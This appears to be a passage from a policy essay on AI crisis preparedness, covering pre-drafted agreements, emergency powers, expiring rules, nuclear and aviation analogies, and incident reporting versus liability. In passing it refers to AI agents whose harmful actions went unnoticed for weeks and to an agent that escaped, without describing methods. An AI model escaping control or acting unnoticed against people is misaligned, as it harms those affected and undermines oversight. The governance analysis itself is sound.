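Wilkinson and colleagues mainly propose drafting agreements in advance. Governments did this with hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer but turned out to warm the climate. An American-led draft to phase them down was ready years before countries adopted it in Kigali in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues also propose emergency powers that start automatically under preset conditions, with courts to prevent abuse. Officials could then demand data from companies or temporarily restrict an AI system. Other proposals include private channels between rival governments, joint teams of technical experts and regular exercises.

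Drafting early should save time, but governments may use whatever is ready even if it doesn't quite fit, as Congress did with the drug law of 1962. The study recommends agreements made of separate parts, so that governments can use only those that suit the crisis. Automatic powers have a similar problem, because somebody has to define the trigger in advance. California had set a threshold for incident reports, and the best-known AI incident of the year fell below it.

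*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes that governments work out what they need to be able to do in many different emergencies, instead of ranking the emergencies by likelihood, because experts' estimates about the future of AI differ enormously. Britain might have done better against Covid-19 if it had planned this way, since mass testing is useful against many diseases. Politicians would still have to decide how much to spend, which depends on how likely they think a crisis is.

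Governments have begun some of this work. RAND, an American research organisation, published an outline for responding to a loss of control in 2025. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, but Zhang and colleagues consider the country's measures for preventing an AI catastrophe underdeveloped. NIST plans new guidance and may hold exercises, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The Future Society (2026), a nonprofit that held a meeting on AI incidents in 2025, concluded that the capacity to respond "exists on paper only".

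### General defences and expiring rules

Sceptics prefer defences that would be useful even if the predicted disaster never came. In November a Democratic and a Republican senator asked the White House to better protect banks, critical infrastructure and widely used software against attacks that use AI. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) adds that a series of computer failures had just halted air travel in the United States and disrupted some banking services. The homeland security secretary blamed ageing computers, not attackers, so replacing those computers and keeping backups would help whether or not the fears about AI are justified.

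The senators also want companies and agencies to adopt AI tools for defence more quickly. This could partly defeat the purpose, because a defensive agent needs wide access to the systems it protects, so a fault in it could spread through all of them. The faulty security update of 2024 caused this kind of failure, although it didn't involve AI.

An expiry date protects the public from a rule that outlives the danger, and makes legislators look at the evidence again. It can also end a good rule by accident. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created a programme to protect dangerous chemical plants from terrorists. The House voted by a huge majority to renew it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, so its legal authority lapsed in July 2023 and inspections stopped. For incident reporting, it would be better to require a review by a set date and keep the rule in force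 until it is repealed. Automatic expiry is better suited to drastic measures, such as a halt to training, because they do more harm if they turn out to be unnecessary.

### What nuclear power and aviation leave out

Many of these proposals borrow from nuclear power or aviation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to suggest how to govern AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies do much of the research and that software is hard to detect. A country needs uranium or plutonium to build a nuclear bomb, and inspectors can look for these materials. The closest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, but people also use them for harmless work, and anyone with a copy of a trained model can run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

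Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it shows which policies won't transfer. The American plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946 partly because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve the American lead. One of the works she reviews concludes that rivals are unlikely to accept AI rules that preserve a competitor's lead. Another finds that countries need a lot of trust to share complex nuclear safety technology, because sharing it may reveal secrets. If that holds for AI, the United States and China could exchange incident reports long before they let each other inspect a model.

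Aviation is a better guide to investigating accidents, but it offers no guidance on detecting them. Everyone knows when an airliner has crashed, whereas AI companies have taken weeks or months to notice what their agents did. An investigation board would see only what companies looked for and reported, unless the law also required them to monitor their agents and keep the records. Airline passengers also choose to fly and can avoid an airline with a bad record. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had no such choice, so a careless AI company would lose less business than a careless airline.

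### Where the remedies agree and conflict

Compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses has the widest support. It would expose warnings that a company has explained away, reveal interactions that nobody foresaw and make it harder to hide a profitable hazard. A legal duty to report would also continue after public attention had moved on. Sceptics can support reporting because it makes trial and error work better, and Narayanan and Kapoor want research that reduces uncertainty. Independent investigation and tested recovery plans have similar appeal, and people can support all three measures without agreeing on the chance of extinction.

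Other remedies conflict with each other. Confining frontier AI to a few licensed companies would make inspection easier, but it would also leave everyone dependent on a few models. Publishing how an agent escaped helps attackers find the flaw as well as helping other developers fix it. Eurasia Review sensibly suggests publishing a summary and keeping the technical report confidential, although outsiders would then have to trust whoever reads the full report.

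The hardest conflict is between blame-free reporting and liability. As Hoefer points out, a candid report sets out what failed, what the engineers knew and when. Other developers need this information to prevent a repeat, but victims' lawyers also need it to win in court. Companies will write less in their reports if courts have full access to them. But if companies can protect evidence by putting it in a report, victims will struggle to prove their cases, since nearly all the evidence about an AI agent belongs to its developer.

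Rules for AI could adopt the compromise in the American air crash rules, which keep investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits but leave the underlying facts available. For AI, those facts would include the agent's logs, so a company could not keep them out of court by reporting the incident. GovAI proposes testing a "safe harbor", or limited legal protection, for companies that report early and candidly, and the EU's code already states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The protection could be strongest for near misses, where nobody has been hurt and there is usually nobody to compensate. A company that concealed an incident should lose the protection, because otherwise keeping quiet would often be the safer choice.
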